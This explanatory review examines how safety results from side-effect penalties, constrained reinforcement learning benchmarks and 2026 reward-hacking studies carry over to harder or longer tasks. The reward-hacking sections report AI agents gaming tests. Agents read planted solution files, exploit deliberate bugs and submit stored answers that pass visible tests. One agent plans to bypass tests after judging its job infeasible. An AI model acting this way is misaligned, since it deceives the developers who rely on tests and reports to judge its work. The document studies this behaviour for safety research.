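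SafeLife is much more complex than the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues estimate that the gridworlds have dozens of states and SafeLife has billions. A gridworld level has one possible side effect, which happens immediately, whereas a SafeLife level has many, and small disturbances can spread over time. Some SafeLife levels also contain spawners, which produce new yellow cells at random.

Adding randomness to the environment was enough to break one simple safety method. Wainwright and Eckersley penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting condition. On prune levels without spawners, a penalty of 1.0 reduced the damage to green patterns from 0.27 to 0.19 of the maximum, while the completed share of the task fell only from 0.76 to 0.70. With spawners present, the same penalty cut the completed share from 0.76 to 0.29. It reduced damage to the green patterns, but disruption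 of the yellow ones rose from 0.09 to 0.87 because the agent destroyed newly spawned cells to restore the board to its original condition. Preserving the starting state is nearly equivalent to avoiding damage only when the board doesn't change by itself.

The original version of AUP assigned a random reward to every state and learned the values of actions in a table, with a separate entry for each state. In an environment with billions of states, the agent would never visit most of them, so it would never learn their values. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote in 2019 that AUP needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing worlds.

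Turner and colleagues kept the formula but changed nearly all of its inputs. Their agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw. They used these observations to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder compressed each view of the board to a single number, which became the reward for the only auxiliary goal. Over the next million steps, a second network learned how well the agent could pursue this goal from different positions. The agent then trained with the AUP penalty for the remaining 3.9 million steps, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The gradual increase matters because an agent that faces a heavy penalty too early learns to stand still. The method never used the side-effect score or any information that green cells were special.

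### The 2020 results

The main baseline was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm trained on the task reward alone. Turner and colleagues also tested DQN, an older algorithm trained without a penalty, and a "naive" version of PPO with the penalty for changed cells. The table compares AUP with plain PPO on the four tasks.

| Task | Board | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
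|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Still | Higher | 28% |
| append-still | Still, with more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| append-spawn | With random spawners | 111% | 39% |
| prune-still-easy | Still | About the same | About 75% |

AUP reduced side effects on every task, but the size of the reduction varied a great deal. Adding green cells to append-still-easy shrank the reduction from 72% to 37%, while adding spawners shrank it only to 61%. The worst side-effect result came on prune-still-easy, so changing the kind of task hurt more than either way of making the append task harder. One possible reason is that Turner and colleagues chose the method's settings on append-still-easy and then used them on every task.

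AUP's worst task for reward was append-still, where it earned less than both PPO and DQN. It increased reward on two other tasks, which is odd for a safety penalty. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also happened to guide the agent towards useful behaviour during learning, a benefit that would be specific to imperfectly trained agents.

The ranking of AUP and the naive penalty depended on whether the patterns on the board moved. On prune-still-easy and append-still, agents trained with the naive penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP agents but earned somewhat less reward. On append-spawn, the naive agents usually earned no reward at all. Someone who cared mainly about side effects and had results only from the still boards could reasonably have chosen the naive penalty, which would have been the wrong method for append-spawn.

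Advice about how many auxiliary goals to use also failed to carry over. In the gridworlds, adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects without hurting task performance. In SafeLife, one auxiliary goal worked well but four or eight worked badly, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why.

The possible exception to the gridworld rule is a variant of AUP that replaced the autoencoder with a random formula applied to a shrunken picture of the board. It reduced side effects only slightly, or not at all, on the three still tasks, but on append-spawn it matched AUP's reward and cut side effects by 48%. This suggests that poor results in a simple setting don't always rule out a method in a more complicated one, but the evidence is weak because the paper also describes the variant's performance on append-spawn as extremely poor, which contradicts the reported result.

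All of these figures should be treated with caution, partly because the results depended on which levels the random generator produced. In a separate set of runs on append-still-easy, with the same default settings, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's, rather than 28%. With that much variation within a single task, it is hard to conclude much from the difference between 39% and 63% on different tasks.

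The other is that Turner and colleagues tested agents on the same levels they had trained on, normally only eight. When agents trained on more levels, side effects tended to rise, although even the worst AUP settings beat PPO. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, used a stricter test, with 100 levels that their agents had never seen. They trained one agent only to avoid side effects, then trained a second to do the task while staying close to what the first would do. A safety agent trained on one SafeLife task could guide agents on other tasks without retraining, and the results were competitive with a penalty applied directly to each task. Unlike AUP, this method learned from SafeLife's own measurements of side effects, which would not be available in a real workplace.

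AUP's central idea, penalising changes in the agent's ability to pursue an arbitrary goal, still reduced damage in a much larger world without anyone having to list that damage in advance. The original implementation and its settings did not carry over. A 2019 forecast that "AUP will reduce side effects in SafeLife" would have been right only if it allowed for a redesign that did not yet exist.

### Keeping a cost below a limit

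When designers can list the harms they care about, they can address them more directly by assigning a cost to each harm and requiring the agent to keep its total cost under a limit. This approach is called constrained reinforcement learning. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed making it the standard way to study safety during trial-and-error learning.

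The problem is to maximise the expected reward *V* while keeping the expected cost *C* at or below a limit *d*. *Lagrangian methods* turn this into an ordinary reward problem by putting a price on cost. The agent maximises

V − μ(C − d)

and the algorithm adjusts the price μ as training proceeds, raising it while the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below.

Suppose a robot can cut through a hazardous area for a reward of 30 and a cost of 60, or go around it for a reward of 24 and a cost of 20, and the cost limit is 25. The penalty per unit of cost, μ, starts at zero, so the robot first learns the shortcut. The shortcut's cost exceeds the limit, so μ rises. Once μ passes 0.15, the detour scores higher, and the designer doesn't have to know that value in advance.

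At each update, *constrained policy optimization* (CPO) looks for the change in behaviour that improves the reward most while staying within the limit or close to it, and it has a mathematical guarantee of doing so. The Lagrangian approach has no such guarantee at each update, and agents can exceed the limit while the penalty is still adjusting.

Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot environments with separate rewards and costs, to compare such algorithms. According to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* page, the simplest environments were easy to solve, and the hardest may have been too hard for the techniques available at the time. OpenAI's preliminary finding was that Lagrangian versions of two ordinary algorithms, which enforce a cost limit in a simpler way than CPO, did better than CPO. This reversed an earlier result in the field, so the ranking of the two approaches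 had not carried over to the new environments, although the idea of a cost limit had.

A reversal between separate studies can't establish that CPO works in simple environments and fails in complex ones, because implementations and settings differ as well as environments. Later evidence shows how much settings can matter. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) lowered one general PPO setting, which limits how much the agent changes in an update, from 0.3 to 0.1. In the same environment, where a robot pushes a block, this raised the rewards of three safe algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS, which had previously outperformed all three.

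### Three levels of difficulty in CRAX

Safety Gym had several successors, including Safety-Gymnasium and *GUARD* (2023). CRAX, released in June 2026, is the most useful for studying extrapolation because it tests the same algorithms on three levels of each of eight tasks. It also runs much faster than its predecessors. The full evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that an equivalent one on Safety-Gymnasium would have taken close to a year.

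Mostly, one feature changes from level to level within a task.

| Task | What changes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: reach targets | Hazards (mostly passable + solid) | 12 + 0 | 8 + 8 | 12 + 8 |
| Circle: orbit a point | Distance to boundary / hazards | 1.125 / 0 | 1.05 / 1 | 0.975 / 2 |
| Push: move a block to a target | Speed of the target | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Reach: touch a target with an arm | Hazards | 4 | 7 | 10 |
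| Pathway: walk between hazards | Largest gap between hazards | 6 m | 4 m | 2 m |
| Height: walk under a low ceiling | Highest permitted centre of mass | 1.30 m | 1.15 m | 1.00 m |
| Lift: walk with some feet raised | Feet kept off the ground | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Velocity: move forward | Speed limit, relative to a baseline | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The designers numbered the levels by intended difficulty, but the scores don't always follow that order. On Goal, FOCOPS earned 37 points at level 1 and 73 at level 2. Researchers therefore can't assume that moving from level 1 to level 2 adds a fixed amount of difficulty, or fit a trend line across tasks on that assumption.

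Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm from scratch at every level, ten times per task, and counted it as safe on a task if its average cost per episode was below 25. As with the Hex networks, this tests a training method rather than a single agent moved from level 1 to level 3.

The seven safe algorithms each add a cost limit to ordinary training. PPOCost subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. PPOLag, the basic Lagrangian method, makes that multiple adjustable, and PPOPID adjusts it more responsively. P3O raises a penalty while the agent exceeds the limit. CRPO switches between improving the reward and reducing the cost. FOCOPS limits how much each update can change the agent's behaviour, and PPOSauté gives the agent its remaining cost allowance as an input. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, is the baseline.

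| Algorithm | Safe tasks out of 8, at levels 1 / 2 / 3 | Tasks with the best safe reward, at levels 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 2 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 0 |
| PPOCost | 7 / 3 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| PPOLag | 7 / 8 / 8 | 2 / 0 / 0 |
| PPOPID | 8 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| PPOSauté | 3 / 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| P3O | 5 / 6 / 6 | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| FOCOPS | 6 / 7 / 7 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| CRPO | 6 / 5 / 3 | 1 / 2 / 0 |

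The safety ranking at level 1 appears to be of little use for predicting the rankings at higher levels. For the seven safe algorithms, the rank correlation between the numbers of safe tasks at levels 1 and 2 is only 0.16, compared with 0.54 between levels 1 and 3 and 0.85 between levels 2 and 3. These figures are rough because there are only seven algorithms, but they suggest that results at level 2 predicted those at level 3 much better than results at level 1 did.

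Much of the apparent reshuffling comes from the sharp cut-off at 25. PPOPID falls from eight safe tasks to four at level 2, but its costs on the four failed tasks are between 25.2 and 26.5. Algorithms that steer towards a limit finish close to it, so small errors push them to one side or the other. If any cost up to 28 counts as acceptable, PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO each pass at least seven tasks at every level, and their order means very little.

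PPOCost, by contrast, passes seven tasks at level 1, three at level 2 and two at level 3 under either cut-off, and many of its failures are large. On the harder Push levels, its average cost was 333 and then 418. This is consistent with its use of a fixed penalty, which discourages a violation only where the violation earns less reward than the penalty takes away. Harder levels can make violations more rewarding or harder to avoid, and the algorithms with an adjustable penalty could respond by raising it. At level 1, a developer would have had no reason to prefer PPOLag to PPOCost on safety, since both passed seven tasks.

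The level 1 tests on Pathway and Height could not have revealed a difference, because even plain PPO stayed under the limit, though it isn't trained to. On Lift at level 3, five algorithms were safe, but the best of them earned a reward of only 0.1, compared with 16.6 at level 1. They were no longer doing the task in any useful sense, which is the floor effect described earlier. PPOLag's perfect safety record at levels 2 and 3 also came with lower reward. On Goal, its reward fell from 34 at level 1 to 7 at level 3, while P3O earned 56 at level 3 and stayed within the limit.

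The algorithm with the highest safe reward was the same at levels 1 and 3 on only two of the eight tasks, Push and Lift, and the Lift result is meaningless because every safe algorithm scored about zero. With the looser cut-off of 28, it was the same on four tasks. Random variation between training runs explains some of the changes. At level 1, the margin of error with ten runs was about 5% on the easiest tasks but 30% on the hardest, including Push, Lift and Pathway.

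Strengths on particular tasks were more consistent across levels than overall rankings. At all three levels, FOCOPS had the best safe reward on Push and the lowest reward of any algorithm on Velocity. A developer choosing an algorithm for a harder pushing task would therefore learn more from results on an easier pushing task than from average results over the whole suite.

Training on easier levels first can also help an agent at level 3, but not reliably. Tomilin and colleagues divided the same amount of training across the three levels, from easiest to hardest, instead of training only on the hardest. This improved results on Pathway and Height, and on Reach for every algorithm they tried except PPOPID. It did not improve results on Goal.

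The tasks also became harder when Tomilin and colleagues replaced the agent's default input, a list of numbers describing the robot's body and surroundings, with camera images. Four algorithms earned less reward with images on three level 1 tasks, and the constrained ones had more trouble staying within the limit. On the other five tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, not even plain PPO. The three levels don't test the effect of this change, since they vary hazards, speeds and limits but not the type of input.

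CRAX doesn't include CPO, so it doesn't show whether Lagrangian methods would keep the lead over CPO that they had in Safety Gym. It does support adjusting how strongly a limit is enforced during training, an approach that held up at every level where a fixed penalty did not. Level 1 results are a weak basis for predicting which of the algorithms that make this adjustment will perform best at level 3.

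## Reward hacking as tasks get harder and longer

CRAX recorded every violation separately from the robot's reward. Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success while defeating its purpose, is harder to count because the score alone doesn't distinguish a successful hack from good work. For example, an agent asked to write a program that passes certain tests might store the expected answers instead of writing code that computes them.

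Harder tasks could raise or lower the rate of reward hacking. An agent that is unlikely to succeed honestly has more to gain from a shortcut, but a harder task may also make the shortcut more difficult to find or use. Four research groups published relevant measurements in 2026, and their results are mixed.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) planted shortcuts in text-based games and automatically recorded each time a model used one. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) had agents write large programs, then compared how the programs did on visible and hidden tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) trained small models on a number game with a loophole, then gave them ordinary programming problems to see whether the cheating spread. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu et al., 2026) searched the records of very long programming jobs for attempts to get around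 the tests.

| Study | What counts as hacking | What makes tasks harder | Sample | Result on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | Using a planted shortcut | Fewer guesses, more disks or more shuffling (five levels) | 5 models, 3 games, 10 runs per combination | More hacking in most cases |
| Zhao and colleagues | Visible pass rate minus hidden pass rate | Program size, from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines | 30 tasks, about 2,000 runs | Larger gap |
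| Khalifa and colleagues | Copied or fixed answers, as a share of solutions that pass the visible tests | A harder set of problems | 3 models, 2 problem sets | Less hacking |
| Desai and colleagues | Actions that a language-model judge rates as attempts to bypass the tests | No levels; every task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours | 20 tasks, 1,300 runs | No trend measured; attempts in 13.8% of runs |

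### Why the direction can differ

Suppose researchers run an agent 100 times at each of three difficulty levels (all numbers here are invented). As the task gets harder, the agent tries to cheat more often, but its attempts succeed less often (90%, 60% and 10% of the time). Honest runs also pass less often (80%, 40% and 5%).

| Out of 100 runs | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 10 | 30 | 60 |
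| Runs that pass by cheating | 9 | 18 | 6 |
| Runs that pass honestly | 72 | 28 | 2 |
| Cheating as a share of passing runs | 11% | 39% | 75% |

As tasks get harder, attempts to cheat rise steadily, successful cheating rises and then falls, and cheating makes up a growing share of the passing runs. Between the medium and hard levels, researchers would report a steep increase if they counted attempts but a steep drop if they counted successful cheating.

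Khalifa and colleagues measure cheating as a share of passing solutions so that a model that fails everything doesn't appear honest. This avoids a floor effect, but the share also depends on honest ability, because it rises when honest solutions become rarer. Zhao and colleagues subtract the pass rate on hidden tests from the pass rate on visible tests. This difference would isolate successful cheating only if every honest program that passed the visible tests also passed the hidden ones.

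### Harder games, more hacking

Roth and colleagues built their test suite, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, by giving models a simulated file system alongside each game. The file system contained a file with the solution and a copy of the game's code with a deliberate bug. Because the researchers had planted both shortcuts, software could detect when a model used them, without a human or a second model interpreting its behaviour.

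They tested difficulty in three single-player games:

- Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word, with the number of guesses cut from six to two
- Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, with three to seven disks
- the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order, with 5 to 50 random moves to undo.

Five models (GPT-5-Codex, Kimi K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each played ten games at every level, for a total of 750 games. Hacking increased from level to level for most models and games.

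Five hacks in ten games are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%, so a difference between two neighbouring levels is little evidence of a real one. The consistent order across all five levels is better evidence, because if difficulty had no effect, five different rates would line up from lowest to highest by chance only once in 120 times.

The design also helps separate difficulty from length. The shortest solution to Tower of Hanoi grows from 7 moves with three disks to 127 with seven, but Wordle gets shorter as it gets harder. An increase in cheating across most of the games is therefore unlikely to come only from having more turns. A falling chance of honest success is a more likely cause, and there are examples of this elsewhere. Khalifa and colleagues saw OpenAI's o4-mini occasionally cheat at their number game when it could not find a correct answer. Desai and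 colleagues describe an agent that worked for about 25 steps, concluded that the job was infeasible, and began planning to bypass the tests.

In a separate experiment, Roth and colleagues raised the stated stakes by promising rewards and punishments in some prompts and threatening to replace the model in others. Hacking rates hardly changed, and Claude and Gemini hacked somewhat less under greater pressure. The prospect of failing seems to matter more than the stated consequences.

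Opening a file may not be cheating. The standard prompts told models about the file system without saying which files were off limits, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. But curiosity alone wouldn't explain why hacking becomes more common when a player has fewer guesses. Some of the published reasoning also describes the action as an exploit or a cheat before the model takes it.

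Roth and colleagues also tested whether written rules, like the company's in the earlier example, reduce hacking. They compared prompts that only told the model to win, prompts that told it to follow the rules, and prompts that explicitly banned hacking. Each stricter wording reduced hacking in every model, but even the ban did not eliminate it. They varied the wording and the difficulty in separate experiments, so their results don't show whether the ban works as well with two guesses as with six.

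### Harder shortcuts, less hacking

The same researchers found the opposite effect when they kept Wordle the same but made the solution file harder to get at. The six levels ranged from giving the file's location in the prompt to encrypting the file and placing it among many irrelevant ones. In 30 runs per model at each level, hacking fell as the file became harder to use. Qwen and Kimi read the file in every run at the easiest level and in none at any other. The easiest level hardly tests dishonesty, since the prompt gave the file's location, but the other three models' hacking kept declining at the harder levels.

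Countdown-Code may show a similar effect in programming, although its evidence is less direct. In its number game, a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model can edit both its solution and the test that checks it, so it can pass without solving the problem. Khalifa and colleagues first trained models on 15,599 worked examples from o4-mini, which had cheated in about 1.2% of them. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test, and some of the models ended up cheating in nearly every game.

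The researchers then tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and on a harder set from the programming site LeetCode. The models could see up to three tests for each problem. A language model flagged solutions that copied the visible answers or returned a fixed value to pass the tests.

| Model | Hacking rate on HumanEval | Hacking rate on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
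| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

These percentages are hacks as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests. If the models had only become worse at solving problems honestly, the shares would have risen, so hacking must have fallen faster than honest success. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from about 69 hacks per 100 other passing solutions (41%) to about 11 (10%). Unless it produced more of those other solutions on the harder problems, which seems unlikely, it hacked at least 80% less often per problem.

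Khalifa and colleagues suggest that greater difficulty makes hacking harder to carry out. It isn't obvious why this would apply to copying an answer, which takes no more skill when the problem is hard. The explanation makes more sense for fixed values, since a single guess such as "true" or "1" may pass all the visible tests on a simple problem but rarely on a complicated one. The two sets also differ in more than difficulty, so something other than difficulty may explain the drop. The grader is also imperfect, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

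One safety comparison did come out the same way on the harder set, LeetCode. Khalifa and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a penalty that reduced its reward whenever it cheated in the number game. Raising the penalty cut hacking from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. The reduction on LeetCode was smaller in percentage points (11 rather than 23) but larger as a proportion (79% rather than 61%). A developer who had tested only on HumanEval could have correctly predicted that the penalty would help on LeetCode, but not by how much.

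### Gaming or inability?

SpecBench offers what looks like the clearest trend with task size. Each task asks an agent to write a complete program, from a small file parser to an operating system's core. The agent gets a description, some starter code and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

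gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

One agent wrote a database program that passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. Its functions for combining two tables, grouping records and filtering the groups each worked separately. But when a hidden test required all three in one query, the grouping code could not find the columns from the combined tables.

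A larger gap came from a run in which an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can execute. The agent submitted a long table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, it had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software kept the table because it had the higher visible score.

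Only the compiler submission is a clear case of gaming. Zhao and colleagues say the database agent was not deliberately hacking, and that deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they inspected by hand. Most gaps came from features that didn't work together or from unusual cases the program handled badly. Khalifa and colleagues would not count such programs as hacks, since an ordinary bug can cause a program to pass visible tests and fail hidden ones.

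To help tell the two explanations apart, Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, while keeping the hidden tests unchanged. If the agents could build a coherent program but had no reason to, the extra tests should have closed the gap. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. Many of the agents apparently couldn't make the features work together even when the visible tests required it.

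A gap between visible and hidden test scores can also appear when nobody optimises for SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for Anthropic under human supervision, using a different set of tests. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the gap came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, an error its original tests never checked for.

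The main result is that the 90th percentile of the gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of a reference solution, or about 50 points from 1,500 to 110,000 lines. This trend describes the worst runs rather than typical ones, but Zhao and colleagues report that the average gap also grew with size. Code size accounts for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

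The 2,000 runs also cover only about 30 programs, so the trend is based on far fewer than 2,000 independent cases. Programming language changes with program size, too. Seven of the nine smallest tasks use Python, whereas all those of 25,000 lines or more use C or Go. A C program usually needs more lines than a Python program that does the same job, and it can fail in different ways. The slope of 27 points may therefore partly reflect the change of language.

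The slope seems better interpreted as a measure of how much visible tests overstate the quality of large programs. That measure is useful to a developer who can't review 100,000 lines of code and relies on the tests, but it is only weak evidence about whether the agent is more likely to *try* to deceive on a larger job.

### Longer runs

A task can also get longer when the agent has more time to work on the same problem. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with SpecBench, agents tried to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. The agents could see how fast each piece ran by itself, but the goal was to speed up the training of a complete model. After 10 steps, the share of tasks where the code ran faster by itself was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share where training ran faster. After 100 steps, the gap was 57.8 points.

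The tasks were the same at both lengths, so differences between tasks can't explain the increase. But the increase can happen without the agent becoming more inclined to cheat. If software tries 100 versions and keeps the one with the best visible score, it tends to pick one whose score is inflated. The developer faces the same risk either way, but limiting the search or checking the final version on fresh tests may reduce it more than telling the agent to be honest.

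In the Wordle experiments, by contrast, the agent's memory of earlier games seemed to affect whether it hacked. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games in a row with the earlier games in memory, and ran each model 20 times. The models often played several games before their first hack, and after that they almost always hacked again. A one-game test would miss much of this behaviour, and the compounding formula would describe it poorly because the hacks come in clusters.

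Desai and colleagues studied 20 much longer tasks, including writing a compiler and building a working copy of a chat service. Agents had between two and ten hours for each task. Thirteen combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task five times. A language model read the record of each run and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more meant the agent had at least taken a step towards a hack, such as probing the hidden checks, and 0.85 or more meant it had submitted work containing a deliberate bypass.

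By this count, 179 runs (13.8%) contained an attempt and 132 (10.2%) ended with a bypass in the submitted work. None of the 132 earned a reward, because the test's defences caught them all. If the bypasses were independent, this result would still be consistent with a success rate of up to about 2%. The rate could be higher than that, because the bypasses came from only 10 of the tasks and so were not independent.

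The zero also reflects the test more than the agents. Before release, the developers had other agents search the tasks for loopholes, and they fixed 12 that those agents found. A company with less thorough checks could face the same attempts and see some of them succeed. Desai and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because they would have recorded a bypass that escaped both the defences and the judge as an honest success.

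They say long tasks may encourage hacking because agents have hours to look for weaknesses, complicated tests have more parts to attack, and cheating can save a lot of work. Hacking attempts used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. Several took 30 to 40 steps or more, so they could not have happened in a ten-step test.

These reasons to expect more hacking on longer tasks are plausible, but SWE-Marathon has no short versions of its tasks to check them against. The rates also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. A different selection of models could have made the 10.2% rate much higher or lower, so we would learn very little about the effect of length by comparing it with a rate from a study of short tasks.

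### Which trends could be extended

Roth and colleagues found that, for a given model, game and shortcut, hacking becomes more common as honest success becomes less likely. The direction of this relationship is the best candidate for extrapolation, so researchers could reasonably expect more hacking with eight disks than with seven. The size of the increase is unclear because ten runs per level are too few to establish the shape of the curve. By the earlier calculation, about 80 runs per level would be enough to detect a doubling from 20% to 40%, and researchers could predict the eight-disk result before running that test.

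A developer who tracked one shortcut as tasks got harder could make a prediction about that shortcut but would not learn much about others. Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games with four kinds of hack, two of which involved reading or changing an opponent's instructions. Across models, the rank correlation between using the solution file and exploiting a planted bug was only about 0.08. Small samples and differences between the games explain some of that weakness, but the larger contrasts are hard to explain by chance. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs and used the solution file in 10%, while o3 never read the instructions but used the solution file in 29%.

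SpecBench's slope might extend to somewhat larger programs of the same kind. If it does, the gap would grow by about 26 points from 110,000 lines to a million. But the gap can't exceed 100 points, and some runs on the larger tasks have already reached that. It also can't exceed the visible pass rate, so an agent that passes only 20% of the visible tests can have a gap of at most 20 points. On the compiler task, some programs that didn't work at all had a gap of zero. Once tasks become too hard for agents to pass the visible tests, the gap will shrink even as the programs get worse.

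A better test of this trend would be to extend the same program in stages, such as a database with 5, 10, 20 and 40 features, all in one language. Reviewers who did not know the program's size could then sort the hidden-test failures into deliberate hacks and ordinary faults. If only the faults increased with size, the trend would predict lower reliability in larger programs, rather than more cheating.

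Researchers cannot extrapolate the attempt rate in SWE-Marathon until they have measured it on shorter versions of the same tasks. They could ask for one component of the compiler, then several, then all of it, with the same models, defences and judge each time. They would need to report attempts separately from successful bypasses, since stronger defences may lower one without affecting the other. The fall that Khalifa and colleagues found between HumanEval and LeetCode cannot be extrapolated either, because it compares two different problem sets rather than versions of the same tasks.

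Better models complicate all of these forecasts, because tasks that were hard for older models may be easy for newer ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), another test of reward hacking in programming, found that hacking generally declined as models solved more of its problems, though o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate on the nine ambiguous ones. The researchers could not rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks instead of becoming rarer.

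To find out, researchers could first run each task without any shortcut to measure how often a model succeeds honestly, then run it with the shortcut in place. The games in Hack-Verifiable TextArena would suit this well because they already worked before the shortcuts were added. If older and newer models hack equally often on tasks where they have the same chance of honest success, a low hacking rate on today's tests would mostly mean that the tests have become easy.

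## Inconsistent errors as tasks get harder

An agent that opens the solution file in every game has a consistent fault. One with inconsistent errors may delete the wrong file in one run, misread an instruction in the next and then do the job properly. An agent that keeps pursuing the wrong goal needs different safety precautions from one that makes erratic mistakes.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that erratic failure becomes more common as intelligence increases, so very capable AI systems might be a "hot mess" rather than single-minded pursuers of a wrong goal. The evidence was a small survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how coherent their behaviour was. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to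 measure the effect directly in AI models.

### Splitting an error into two parts

Suppose the company from the earlier example runs ten tasks ten times each and finds 10 unsafe runs. They could all come from one task, or there could be one in each task. The unsafe rate is 10% either way, but only the first pattern is consistent. A standard formula from statistics separates the two:

error = bias² + variance

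Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the intended result, and variance measures how much individual results differ from the average. If a share *u* of the runs on a task are unsafe, the error is *u*, the squared bias is *u*² and the variance is *u*(1 − *u*). *Error-incoherence* is the total variance across all tasks divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when a model makes the same errors every time, to 1, when its errors are entirely inconsistent.

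| Invented case | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 unsafe runs on one task | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| One unsafe run on each task | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Older model | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Newer model | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The newer model has two thirds less squared bias than the older one but only a quarter less variance, so its error-incoherence is higher. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean that a model has become more erratic.

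### The experiments

Hägele and colleagues used four kinds of task, each with a defined correct result:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge)
- SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and unit tests check the repair
- questions about advanced AI risk, such as whether a model would accept being shut down or having its goals changed
- a synthetic task, in which small networks learned to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

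The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier. Each model answered every question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers varied the example questions in the prompt, using ten sets of examples with three answers for each. A check with 100 answers per question suggested that 30 were enough for a stable average over a question set, though not necessarily for a single question.

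The multiple-choice results mainly use an error measure based on the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives each answer. Squared error, which the table above uses, showed the same general pattern.

### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, or by how many actions it took on SWE-bench. Error-incoherence rose with length for all the main models and in every kind of task. They call this their most robust finding.

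On GPQA, however, bias and variance both rose with reasoning length, and variance rose faster. Models were therefore more likely to make the same mistake repeatedly on hard questions, though someone who saw only the ratio could conclude the opposite.

On SWE-bench, part of the increase may come from the limits on each run. The researchers stopped runs after 250 messages or an hour and scored them as if the agent had changed nothing. Some attempts at a long task would hit a limit and others would not, which would look like inconsistency.

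Models usually reason for longer about harder questions, so the researchers also split each model's attempts at the same question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Differences between questions can't explain this, but long reasoning may not cause the inconsistency. A model may instead reason for longer because it is wavering between answers.

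Telling models to reason for longer, by contrast, improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. A forecast based only on the amount of reasoning would therefore often get the direction of change wrong if the extra reasoning came from a change of settings.

Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced variance. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. An agent that makes payments can't use this method as easily, because it can't repeat a payment to average the results.

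### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, the researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the largest they used from that family, reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, but the effect of size on error-incoherence differed between easy and hard questions.

On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as models got larger. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. Bias fell with model size at a similar rate in all question groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error.

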